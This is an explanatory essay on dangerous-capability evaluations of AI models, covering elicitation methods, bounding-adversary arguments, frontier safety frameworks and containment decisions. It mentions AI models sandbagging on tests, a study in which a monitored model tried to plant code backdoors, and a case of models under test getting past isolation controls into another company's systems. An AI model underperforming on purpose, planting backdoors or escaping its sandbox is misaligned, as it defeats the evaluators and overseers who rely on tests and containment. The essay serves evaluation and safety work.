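# Eliciting dangerous capabilities in AI model evaluations, and how the results set containment

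## How capability tests come to decide containment

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. These evaluations usually cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that might speed up AI research or undermine human control. Developers run them on new models, mostly before release, and use the results to decide how tightly to contain each model.

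The developer's staff use the model's score on a test, along with what they know about the people who might use the model, to make a threat estimate of how likely and how severe harm would be. They then decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company's own rules call for stronger protection. If it has, the company tightens containment, which covers who may use the model, what it may reach, which requests it will serve, and how the company guards the model's files and the places where it runs tests. An error in either the score or the threat estimate can lead to the wrong containment, even if the other is accurate.

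### The four steps of an evaluation

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer's essay for the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a practical definition. A capability evaluation produces an upper bound on how high the models in a particular deployment will score on some measure of risk. Clymer breaks the work into four steps. In a hypothetical case that illustrates them, a developer is about to sell access to a model and worries that small criminal groups will use it to break into company networks.

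1. Specify a risk metric. The developer picks the quantity it actually cares about, say the number of company networks that such groups take over in a year with the model's help. Nobody can observe this before release.
2. Construct a proxy task. The testers build something similar that they can observe. Here it is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack or defence. They set up twenty practice networks, each with a protected file for the model to reach.
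3. Elicit. The testers try to bring out the model's best performance, using prompts, tools, a larger computing budget, sometimes extra training. They usually add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. They may also use a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse, because a refusal is no evidence about skill. Suppose the model reaches the file in six networks out of twenty.
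4. Extrapolate. The developer goes from six in twenty to a bound on networks per year. This takes facts that the range did not contain, such as how real networks differ from practice ones, whether defenders would notice, and how many groups would try.

Clymer's example is the study *Adaptive Deployment of Untrusted LLMs Reduces Distributed Threats*. Its risk metric is proportional to the number of backdoors, or hidden ways in, that a model inserts into a company's code during a deployment. The researchers built programming problems in which the model tried to plant backdoors while being monitored. A red team (people playing the attacker) prompted the model towards promising attacks. The researchers then used statistics and game theory to make a conservative estimate of the risk in real use.

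In the criminal case too, the test team stands in for other people, and the bound holds only if the team is at least as dangerous as they are. Clymer calls such a stand-in a bounding adversary. The fourth step involves most of the judgement and has been tested the least.

### What a test can establish

A model's capabilities are what it can do when it tries, and its propensities are what it tends to do. If a model breaks into a practice network when told to, it has shown a capability, but whether it would break into one unasked to finish an ordinary task depends on its propensities. Clymer admits not knowing how to draw this line precisely, and the two can be hard to tell apart because a model that holds back on a test looks much like one that lacks the skill. For misuse by people, capability matters first because the criminal supplies the intention. For harm that a model might do on its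 own initiative, developers look at both. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for instance, the company may accept a model that has reached the lowest of the framework's misalignment levels if staff judge it very unlikely to have the harmful propensities.

Claims about ability also differ in the evidence for them. A result of six networks out of twenty, with those tools and that many attempts, is measured ability because somebody observed it under stated conditions.

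A bounded ability is one that someone argues does not exceed a certain level. Clymer imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The team has more people than the likely pool of such terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled. If the team cannot get the model to perform the dangerous task, the terrorists probably cannot either. No terrorist takes part in the test, so the conclusion depends on the comparison of labour and skill.

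An assumed ability is one that a developer takes as given without having shown that the model has it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its tests had not settled the matter, but it slowed development anyway, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. Acting on such an assumption can be sensible when testing is slow and the possible harm is large, but it causes problems when people later cite the assumed ability as though it had been measured.

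### The forms of containment

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which compares twelve companies' rules, uses "containment" only for information security that stops people from stealing a model or the model from copying itself to outside systems. More broadly, the term covers five kinds of limit.

Access limits determine who may use a model or parts of it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but reserve its most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers. A limit can also apply to everyone outside the company. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security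 measures could keep up.

Misuse safeguards work on requests to the model. An October 2024 plan, still on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), has four layers. Access controls fit the safeguards to the expected users. Classifiers, which are models that screen text, check prompts and answers in real time. Slower monitoring reviews the answers afterwards. The last layer looks for and patches new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the other layers.

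Developers also secure the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and, as Google points out, may be able to remove the safeguards trained into it. Developers therefore restrict which employees can access the weights and for how long, and require more than one person to approve access. Weight security also matters because scaffolds and training methods improve, so a model can become more dangerous after its evaluation even if the model itself stays the same. Redwood Research observes that a developer whose model stays on its own secure servers can rerun the tests as methods advance, and respond. If others have copies of the weights, the developer can still rerun the tests but has far fewer ways to restrict the model's use.

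Limits on internal use apply to the company's own staff and the AI agents working alongside them, who often have tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a plan to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models.

Containment also includes isolating test environments, because a test of dangerous ability often runs a capable model with its safeguards turned down, which makes the test itself hazardous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a case in which models under test got past the controls meant to isolate them and into another company's systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, arranges containment by stage, with sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, close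 monitoring once staff use the model, and protection against misuse at scale once the public does.

### How the frameworks tie containment to thresholds

AI companies publish the rules that connect a model's capabilities to its containment in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues describe the ideal form as an if-then rule: if a measurable sign of risk reaches a set level, a measurable sign of control must reach a matching level, and if it cannot, the company stops until it can. The three best-known frameworks follow this pattern to differing degrees.

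OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to a plain rule. Its latest published version, the second, is dated 15 April 2025 and has two main capability levels. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. The framework may soon change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

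Google DeepMind follows version 3.1 of Google's framework, published on 17 April 2026. The main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, each defined as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a given path. Below these are alert thresholds, which a model should reach before it reaches a critical level, and the newer Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is significant but short of severe. For each critical level, Google recommends a grade of security for the model's weights, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommends grade "2+" for the cyber level, arguing that defenders can adapt and that anything stricter would hold back innovation too much. It recommends grade 4 for a model that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost. Before Google releases a model at a critical level externally, an internal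 governance body must also accept a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. It sets four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Cyberattack has no threshold of its own, so the criminal groups in the example above would trip a named threshold at OpenAI or Google but not at Anthropic, though Anthropic could still choose to act. For each threshold, the policy lists what the company plans to do and, separately, what the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic undertakes only the company plans. Earlier versions were stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had committed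 to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers could end up setting the pace.

The evidence from Stelling and colleagues suggests that these frameworks bind companies only loosely. They scored twelve frameworks, as they stood in 2025, against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores cover only written commitments, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. The newer frameworks still leave much to judgment. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective,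 and at Anthropic the chief executive and one designated officer make the final decision.

So a low score can settle the question of containment, while a high score opens a discussion. Google's framework treats a model that reaches none of the levels as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, with no further argument about safeguards. The tests therefore influence containment most when they find no dangerous capabilities, which is also when a poor test is hardest to spot.

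### Two errors

Weak elicitation leads to inadequate containment. Suppose the model succeeds against one of the practice networks on one try in ten. A tester who allows a single attempt will most likely record a failure, but a criminal who can make ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The difference between what the evaluation got out of the model and what the relevant actor could get is called the elicitation gap, and it affects every later step that relies on the result. Evaluations can miss even basic techniques. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out standard methods such as best-of-N, where the tester draws several answers and keeps the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons in writing before it answers. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Google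 warns in its framework that outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting an ability than the developer did.

The test scenario can cause the opposite error, an overestimate of the threat. Suppose the testers, to save time, start the model inside each practice network with a working employee password. A result of six out of twenty then fairly measures what the model does once it is inside, but gives no evidence about whether it can get in. If getting in is the hard part for a small criminal group, the threat estimate is too high, and the developer may withhold the model from security teams who would have used it for defence. Even milder measures can hinder legitimate users. Axios reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate work as misuse. The containment may also target the wrong people. Those who already hold a working password are mostly employees and contractors,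 and a check on customers for criminal connections would let nearly all of them through. OpenAI describes the Critical cyber level as what a model can do "with the right tools and access", so the interpretation of a result depends heavily on how much those tools and that access contributed to it.

Weak elicitation makes Clymer's upper bound false, because the true figure lies above it. If the test scenario supplies an ability, the bound remains true but is loose, or it becomes a bound on a different threat. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists an intention to evaluate models without underestimating them among the shared elements. That commitment guards only against a false bound. The priority is defensible, since a false bound can let a catastrophe through, while a loose one mostly wastes money and prevents useful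 work. But a developer that rounds its estimates up at every step will eventually be unable to rule out anything for any model, and can then no longer use the tests to distinguish between models.

The errors can also occur together. If a team allows one attempt per network and hands over the password, a result of six out of twenty could be roughly right for the criminals by accident, but nobody could know that from the score.

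## Deciding whose use of the model the test stands for

Before testers write a prompt, they have to decide whose use of the model the test should represent. A model that fails for a student with a free afternoon may succeed for professionals who spend months building software around it. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, guidance from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Malicious users differ in how much of that gain they can achieve because, according to the institute, they vary in their skill with elicitation techniques, in the subject knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in their access to computing power.

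### Two kinds of elicitation

In the essay for Redwood Research, Clymer divides elicitation by where the danger comes from. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a person could get out of a model by prompting it, building a scaffold around it or training it further. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts a limit on what the model might do by itself if something in real use triggers dangerous behaviour that the tests didn't.

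The techniques for testing the two risks overlap. The developer uses a red team to stand in for criminals who would misuse the model, and a modified model to show what would happen if the real one behaved as badly as it plausibly could. An evaluation on the practice networks might need both. A red team would first try to make the model break in, as a criminal customer would. The developer would then ask whether the model could do better than its results suggest, for instance because it was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

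Clymer considers a red team fairly easy to judge, because judging it means comparing people and skills. A modified model allows no such comparison, so the developer has to list the reasons the model might underperform and argue that each is unlikely or that training has removed it. Clymer's list includes sandbagging, a learned aversion to harmful tasks, and a habit of imitating how humans work even when the model has better methods. Aversion to harm probably shows up on many tasks, so including a few dangerous examples in a helpful-only model's training should remove it. Sandbagging is harder to remove because a model could do it only on the few tasks that matter most, which general training may never cover.

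### The bounding-adversary argument

The claim that a red team's failure shows a limit on what attackers can do depends on five premises. Clymer states the ones about comparing resources and keeping the deployment fixed, and the rest follow from treating the red team as a substitute for attackers.

1. Coverage: the people whom the team stands for include everyone likely to attempt the harm.
2. Resources: the team has at least as much skill, subject knowledge, labour and computing as those people have between them.
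3. Access: the team's version of the model is at least as useful to an attacker as any version that attackers can reach.
4. Effort: the team tries as hard as a motivated attacker would.
5. Timing: attackers will not have better methods during the deployment than the team had during the test.

If all five hold, attackers probably cannot get the model to perform dangerously in ways the team could not, although a weak attacker can still stumble on a prompt that a strong team missed.

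The argument works best for lone actors, such as the terrorists in Clymer's example of the 100 contractors. The comparison has to be with the whole pool of such people. Suppose 5,000 people each had one chance in a thousand of finding a working approach. The chance that at least one succeeds is above 99% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰), but a tester who imitated any one of them would almost always fail. Nobody has a register of such people, so the size of the pool has to be estimated. Average skill can also mislead, because one disaffected microbiologist may know more about the relevant subject than all 100 contractors, which is a reason to put specialists on the team.

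A criminal group strains the resources premise mainly because it can have more time than the testers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, describes a non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The code uses this profile for attacks on the developer itself, but a group that rents the model to attack other companies could look much the same. METR designed an example testing protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month, which is more money than the criminals have but less time. If "several months" means four, the criminals have about 840 working days of labour, and a developer with 20 working days would need 42 people to match them. Even 42 people may not be enough, because some work has to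 happen in sequence. However, the criminals must spend part of their time on the operation itself, which leaves less for improving the model.

Evaluators mostly cannot compare their own use of a model with a state's. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that evaluators may lack a state's resources and expertise, and that they cannot tell how far short they fall because the state's abilities are classified. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with EU and Californian law, has the same problem with nuclear weapons, because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

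The 2024 paper offers a partial solution. It argues that if a model does not go far beyond human ability, a state may find it easier to use its own specialists than to invest in eliciting the model. This argument depends on what the state would bother to get from the model rather than what it could get, and it no longer holds once the model offers new abilities or large savings. OpenAI says that Astra meets its Critical threshold, which suggests that a developer can no longer rely on this argument for cyberattacks.

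Clymer doubts that any developer could build a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community". But when the open-source community only publishes better scaffolds and training methods, which lone actors then apply to a hosted model, the red team can keep its lead by reading the same publications. It can still miss tricks that circulate privately among criminals. When the community has the weights, the test must stand for the community's own members, and no team can match them.

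A developer can partly check the resources premise by measuring its team against outsiders. Anthropic plans to improve its internal red-teaming until its staff are better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants combined in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for the flaws they report. Meeting that goal would be good evidence about jailbreaks and the kind of people who enter bounty programmes, but it would provide little evidence about skill in weapons work or about attackers who keep their discoveries to themselves.

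### Hosted models and released weights

The timing premise is false for almost any real deployment, because elicitation methods keep improving. For hosted models, Clymer proposes treating the deployment as a series of short, fixed periods. The developer tests under conditions at least as dangerous as today's, assumes that those conditions will hold for a while, and then tests again. The developer can also forecast improvements so that the bound covers the time until the next test.

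Suppose a model scores 30 on a scale where 50 is dangerous, and better elicitation methods add two points a month, so the score will reach 50 after ten months. A developer that hosts the model and retests it every six months will find a score of 42 at the first retest and can project 54 for the second, so it has time to tighten access. If it had released the weights at the start, the model would become dangerous just as soon, but the developer could not withdraw the copies. A developer deciding whether to release weights therefore has to forecast how the model will score with methods that do not yet exist, and it cannot reverse the release if the forecast is wrong.

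Under METR's protocol, evaluators account for this difference by adjusting the measured score for the effort that others may add later. A decision to publish weights has to allow for further fine-tuning, which is extra training on chosen examples. METR (2024) also recommends a safety margin for hosted models, because the developer may improve the model before the next round of tests or outsiders may steal the weights. Theft would in effect release a model that no one had assessed for release. The argument for hosted models therefore depends on the weights being secure, and a developer with weak security should test as if it were going to publish them.

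Retesting also has to happen on time. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks on how often they commit to repeating evaluations, by calendar time and by growth in training compute. Anthropic scored 100%, Naver 90% and Microsoft 75%, but seven of the twelve scored 10% or less, including OpenAI at 0%. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that was graded.

### What the frameworks and the EU code require

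Developers specify the actor in more detail than the effort in their frameworks. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Its threshold for novel weapons concerns well-resourced teams, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry guard against teams backed by top-tier states and against malicious employees with maximal access. The company says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

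OpenAI's governance framework also grades danger partly by who is using the model. The middle tier for biological and chemical threats concerns help to novices, and the top tier includes help to experts developing something new. In cyber, the middle tier concerns small organisations, and the top tier describes a model that needs almost no human skill. At that level, matching the attacker's expertise in a test matters less, because the model supplies it.

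OpenAI treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, whereas Clymer's evaluations produce an upper bound. The two are compatible if evaluators state which actors and what period each bound covers. For example, a failed red-team exercise can give an upper bound for lone actors this quarter and a lower bound for everyone over the model's lifetime. But evaluators can never show that a model is below a threshold from a lower bound alone. OpenAI adds "appropriate safety margins", and the strength of its conclusions depends on the size of those margins.

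In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) proposed a standard that does not depend on naming an actor. It asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that another team would be unlikely to do significantly better. Ideally, a second team then tries to do better. This spares evaluators from guessing about criminals and gives outsiders something to check, though METR described its recommendations as informed guesses that it had not yet confirmed by experiment.

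The EU code requires more than either company's threshold table. Companies that sign it must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation to reduce the risk that testers draw out too little and the risk that the model deceives them. These risks roughly correspond to Clymer's two kinds. At a minimum, the companies must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in each risk scenario and the expected use of the model. Expected use includes the scaffolds and tools of products they are planning or considering, and sometimes those that others already use with similar models.

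Under the code, evaluators also need relevant qualifications, such as a PhD or three years' work in the field, and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. They need enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and engineers to fix bugs and refusals that would lower the score. According to the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

Requiring a team to "match" an attacker is a weaker standard than Clymer's "at least as dangerous". If a developer's estimate of an attacker is as likely to be too low as too high, a team that exactly matches the estimate will be too weak half the time. The state-of-the-art requirement makes up for this with lone actors, who rarely work at the forefront of research, though it will likely give only a loose upper bound on what they could do. A company may be unable to match a state.

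The elicitation rule gives no figures for any actor. The ten-person profile comes from the code's security provisions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) quotes these provisions as requiring companies to name the threat actors that their security should stop. A company could therefore plan its security around professionals and its elicitation around novices, and it would be worth asking why.

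The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. The Act's underlying obligations are mandatory and took effect on 2 August 2025. Hill reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission's AI Office can enforce them one year after that date for new models and two years after it for existing ones.

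### How well the frameworks match effort to actors

Stelling and colleagues also graded the twelve frameworks on whether each company explained why its elicitation was enough to match the efforts of potential attackers. For full marks, a company had to give a reason to think that its methods would yield an upper bound, along with details such as the amount of compute used for fine-tuning.

| Company | Grade for matching elicitation to threat actors |
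|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | 75% |
| G42, Google DeepMind, Meta | 50% |
| Amazon | 25% |
| Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | 0% |

OpenAI led because its framework set out several elicitation strategies in expert detail. Anthropic and Microsoft acknowledged the need to match realistic attackers and listed some methods, but gave no quantities.

Reports on actual models show a similar split. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) took one model from each of eight companies and compared the company's reporting on it with the EU code's elicitation rule. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported methods such as tool use, scaffolds and repeated attempts. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. OpenAI did not specify in its GPT-5 report which evaluations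 used custom training, scaffolds or special prompts, so readers could not tell what kind of attacker each result represented.

### Three actors and the tests they imply

The table below describes three people or groups who might use the model from the earlier example, where the developer had twenty practice networks, to break into companies. The criminal group follows the profile in the EU code, taking "several" months to mean four. The other figures are invented for illustration.

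| Actor | Skill | Money | Computing | Time | Elicitation implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone intruder | Basic technical background | €3,000 | One ordinary account | Two hours a day for six months | Public scaffolds and published prompts; three testers for 20 working days |
| Criminal group | Ten experienced professionals | Up to €1 million | Many accounts and rented servers | Four months, full-time | Helpful-only model, custom scaffold and many attempts; about 42 testers for 20 working days, or ten for four months |
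| State-backed team | Specialists in every stage, some using secret methods | No practical limit | Its own data centres | Years | Fine-tuning on a copy of the weights, with custom tools; no company team can show that it matches |

The lone intruder's 360 hours come to 45 working days, so three testers with a combined 60 days have enough time to stand in for one such person. A hundred intruders would have 4,500 days, though they would duplicate much of each other's work. The criminal group's row lists a helpful-only model on the assumption that professionals will find a way around refusals. The developer should test that assumption separately if its decision depends on it.

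The developer can save effort by starting with the criminal group. If a team with the group's resources cannot get the model into any network, the result covers the lone intruder as well. If the team gets it into six, the developer should run the test again with public tools and less skilled testers before restricting ordinary customers, because the model may be dangerous only when professionals use it. Neither result puts an upper bound on what the state-backed team could do. For that team, the developer has to rely on keeping the weights secure and on an argument about how much the model would add to what the state's own specialists can already do.

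## Choosing the model version, prompts, tools and scaffold

Testers can get much more out of a model without retraining it. A team standing in for the criminal group chooses the model version, prompts, tools and scaffold. Professional criminals would choose these with some care, so careless choices by the testers create an elicitation gap before the first run.

### A version that does not refuse

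When a test records only whether a run solved its task, a model that declines to break into a practice network scores zero, the same as a model that tries and fails. Outright refusals are easy to find in the transcript, but METR's elicitation guidelines list milder forms, in which a model wrongly claims it cannot use the internet, does part of the work and suggests that someone else finish it, or describes the task instead of doing it. These look like a lack of skill unless someone reads the transcripts. The AI Security Institute found refusals and faulty tool use, among other problems, when it analysed 6,390 transcripts from its own tests.

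SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much the choice of version can matter. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, gave two versions of OpenAI's model a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The launch candidate refused outright. The other version, which OpenAI calls "railfree" and most people call helpful-only, got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on that task. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for the assessment, so the launch candidate's refusal came from its training. Testers therefore need a version without trained refusals, as well as having the filters turned off.

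Safeguards can also lower a score without a refusal. Anthropic described a case in a June 2026 system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model in two configurations. When Fable's classifiers detect cyber work, they hand it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Cyber tests of Fable therefore mostly measure Opus, and Fable scores about as well as Opus on them, while Mythos scores far higher.

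The version with safeguards is still the right one for testing the safeguards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capabilities and the strength of its safeguards as separate claims that need separate set-ups. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final version and a railfree one. OpenAI also asks evaluators to report how many samples were spoiled by refusals. SecureBio did this for an earlier OpenAI model, noting beside the score that it had observed no refusals. Without such a note, a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects limited ability or refusals.

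### Sorting the failures

METR's procedure needs two sets of tasks, a development set and a test set. Testers can study every run on the development set and change whatever they like in response, but they don't use the test set until the end. In the running example, the twenty practice networks would be the test set, and the testers would build perhaps fifteen more for development.

Evaluators first run the model with a plain set-up, which gives them a baseline for measuring later improvements. The AI Security Institute's protocol asks for this baseline, a small pilot study, and precautions against leaking test material into development. METR's minimum set-up lets the model reason in writing, use a command line and see the output, and handle tasks too long for its context window.

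Testers read the failed runs and sort them by cause. METR calls a failure spurious if it has an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. For example, a bug may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have submitted its answer unchecked with most of its budget unspent. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject could usually notice and correct such a failure, and it tends to go in the same direction each time. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. METR calls a failure a tradeoff if fixing it would help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of budget on long tasks, but telling it to hurry will cause mistakes elsewhere.

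Testers fix all the spurious failures on the development set and make an honest attempt to fix the rest. They can stop when they have dealt with every major cause, or with the top five if new kinds of failure keep appearing. They then run the test set, where real failures count as failures. They may fix the cause of a spurious failure and rerun the task, patch the problem and continue the run, or count the failure as a success.

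Counting spurious failures as successes changes what the score means. Suppose the model reaches the file in six of the twenty networks, and the transcripts show that five of the fourteen failures were spurious because a tool crashed in three runs and the model stopped to wait for a human's approval in two. If the testers rerun those five and two succeed, the measured score is eight out of twenty. If they save time by counting all five as successes, the score is eleven, but five of those successes are assumed. Eleven may be a reasonable upper bound, but the testers should not report it as a measured result.

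METR acknowledges that its guidelines will lead testers to underestimate a model if its fixable limitations never show up as specific failures, and to overestimate it if the testers excuse real failures. METR suggests, but does not require, checking the procedure on a password-locked model, which is trained to perform badly unless given a password. If the elicitation works, the locked model should score the same as the unlocked one.

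The procedure also depends on one team's ideas. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), from Palisade Research, notes that studies have often reported weak performance from models that later teams got to perform much better. As a remedy, Palisade hosted two hacking contests in which teams tried to get the best performance out of AI systems, competing with each other and with human players.

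### Five techniques and how they raise a score

The AI Security Institute's protocol lists five ways to improve a model's performance after training.

**Planning prompts** are instructions to think about strategy or break up the task before acting. The model can then build on the intermediate steps it writes down instead of having to reach the answer in a single step.

**Tools** such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access handle tasks that models do unreliably without them, like long arithmetic and recalling obscure facts. In a cyber range, a model also needs tools to take any action at all.

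**Choosing among several answers** helps only as much as the chooser can recognise a good one. If each answer has a 10% chance of being right, as in the earlier example, a perfect chooser would raise the success rate to about 65% with ten answers, while a random one would leave it at 10%. The technique works better for hacking, where success is usually obvious, than for laboratory planning, where nobody knows whether a plan works until they try it.

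**An agent scaffold** lets the model see the result of each action before it takes the next, so it can recover from mistakes. If a task has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of success, the model completes the whole task about 35% of the time without recovery (0.9¹⁰). If it can notice a failed step and retry it once with the same odds, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task about 90% (0.99¹⁰). The gain is smaller when mistakes are hard to see or the model repeats them.

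**Groups of agents** can divide the work, or one copy of the model can criticise another's work and catch errors the other would have carried forward. But copies of one model probably share many blind spots, and information can get lost when one agent hands work to another.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure such techniques on one scale. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the technique. Toolformer, a small model that could use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks although GPT-3 had about 20 times the training compute, so the gain was more than 20.

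| Technique | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning prompts | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | About 10 times higher |
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on questions of fact, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |
| Choosing among answers | A second model picks the best of 100 | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 200 times higher |
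| Agent scaffolds and groups | LATS, a program that directs a model's attempts | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | About 80 times higher |

Davidson and colleagues found gains above 5 for most of the techniques they surveyed. They ran no experiments and took the figures from other papers, mostly the ones that introduced the techniques. The models in those papers are now very old. The tool and best-of-100 examples also involved a little fine-tuning. Developers now train planning and tool use into their models, so the figures are better evidence that cheap techniques once mattered a great deal than a guide to what they add today.

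### What scaffolds add to recent models

By 2024, METR had run versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks that it had kept out of its development work. With the same basic scaffold, OpenAI's training after the initial phase raised the success rate from about 5% to about 30%. METR then put considerable effort into better prompts and tools, and into a second model that chose among eight possible actions at every step. This raised the rate to 38%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one. So a poor scaffold could lower measured ability more easily than a good one could raise it, at least on everyday tasks. METR warned that dangerous tasks might leave more room for improvement, because they are further from what OpenAI had trained the model to do.

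The performance gap between simple and better scaffolds did not close smoothly after that. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared the strongest models in a simple loop with the best agents anyone had built, using the software-engineering benchmark SWE-bench. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The difference later shrank, but the institute could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful or the benchmark had become too easy.

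Results from 2026 differ on whether a product scaffold helps, even for a single model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which uses "harness" for scaffold, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. METR (2026) ran the same model on its own suite of tasks and found no advantage for Claude Code over ReAct, a simple loop of acting and observing the result. METR compared time horizons, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete with a given reliability. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of repeated resamples of the data, while OpenAI's equivalent product, Codex, beat METR's scaffold for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the budget for Opus in Claude Code barely changed its result.

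METR's explanation is that people mostly use these products interactively and check in on the work, whereas its tasks involve no human. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. The most polished product may therefore not be the strongest set-up for a test, even if it is excellent for its intended purpose.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found a larger gap in a controlled comparison on general-assistant tasks such as web research and reading files. Starace published the plan in advance, then ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with up to three attempts at each. One scaffold was ReAct, one had the model write a plan and then carry it out, and one split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold.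 For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but Opus's results on the harder questions contradicted this.

The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault on the provider's side, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. ReAct also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds and no text editor. The other two scaffolds shared a set of tools and gave Opus almost the same advantage, so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than the planning. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, and a model that plans for itself may gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan. More structure did not always help. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, scored only 22.6% on the easier questions when it had to plan first.

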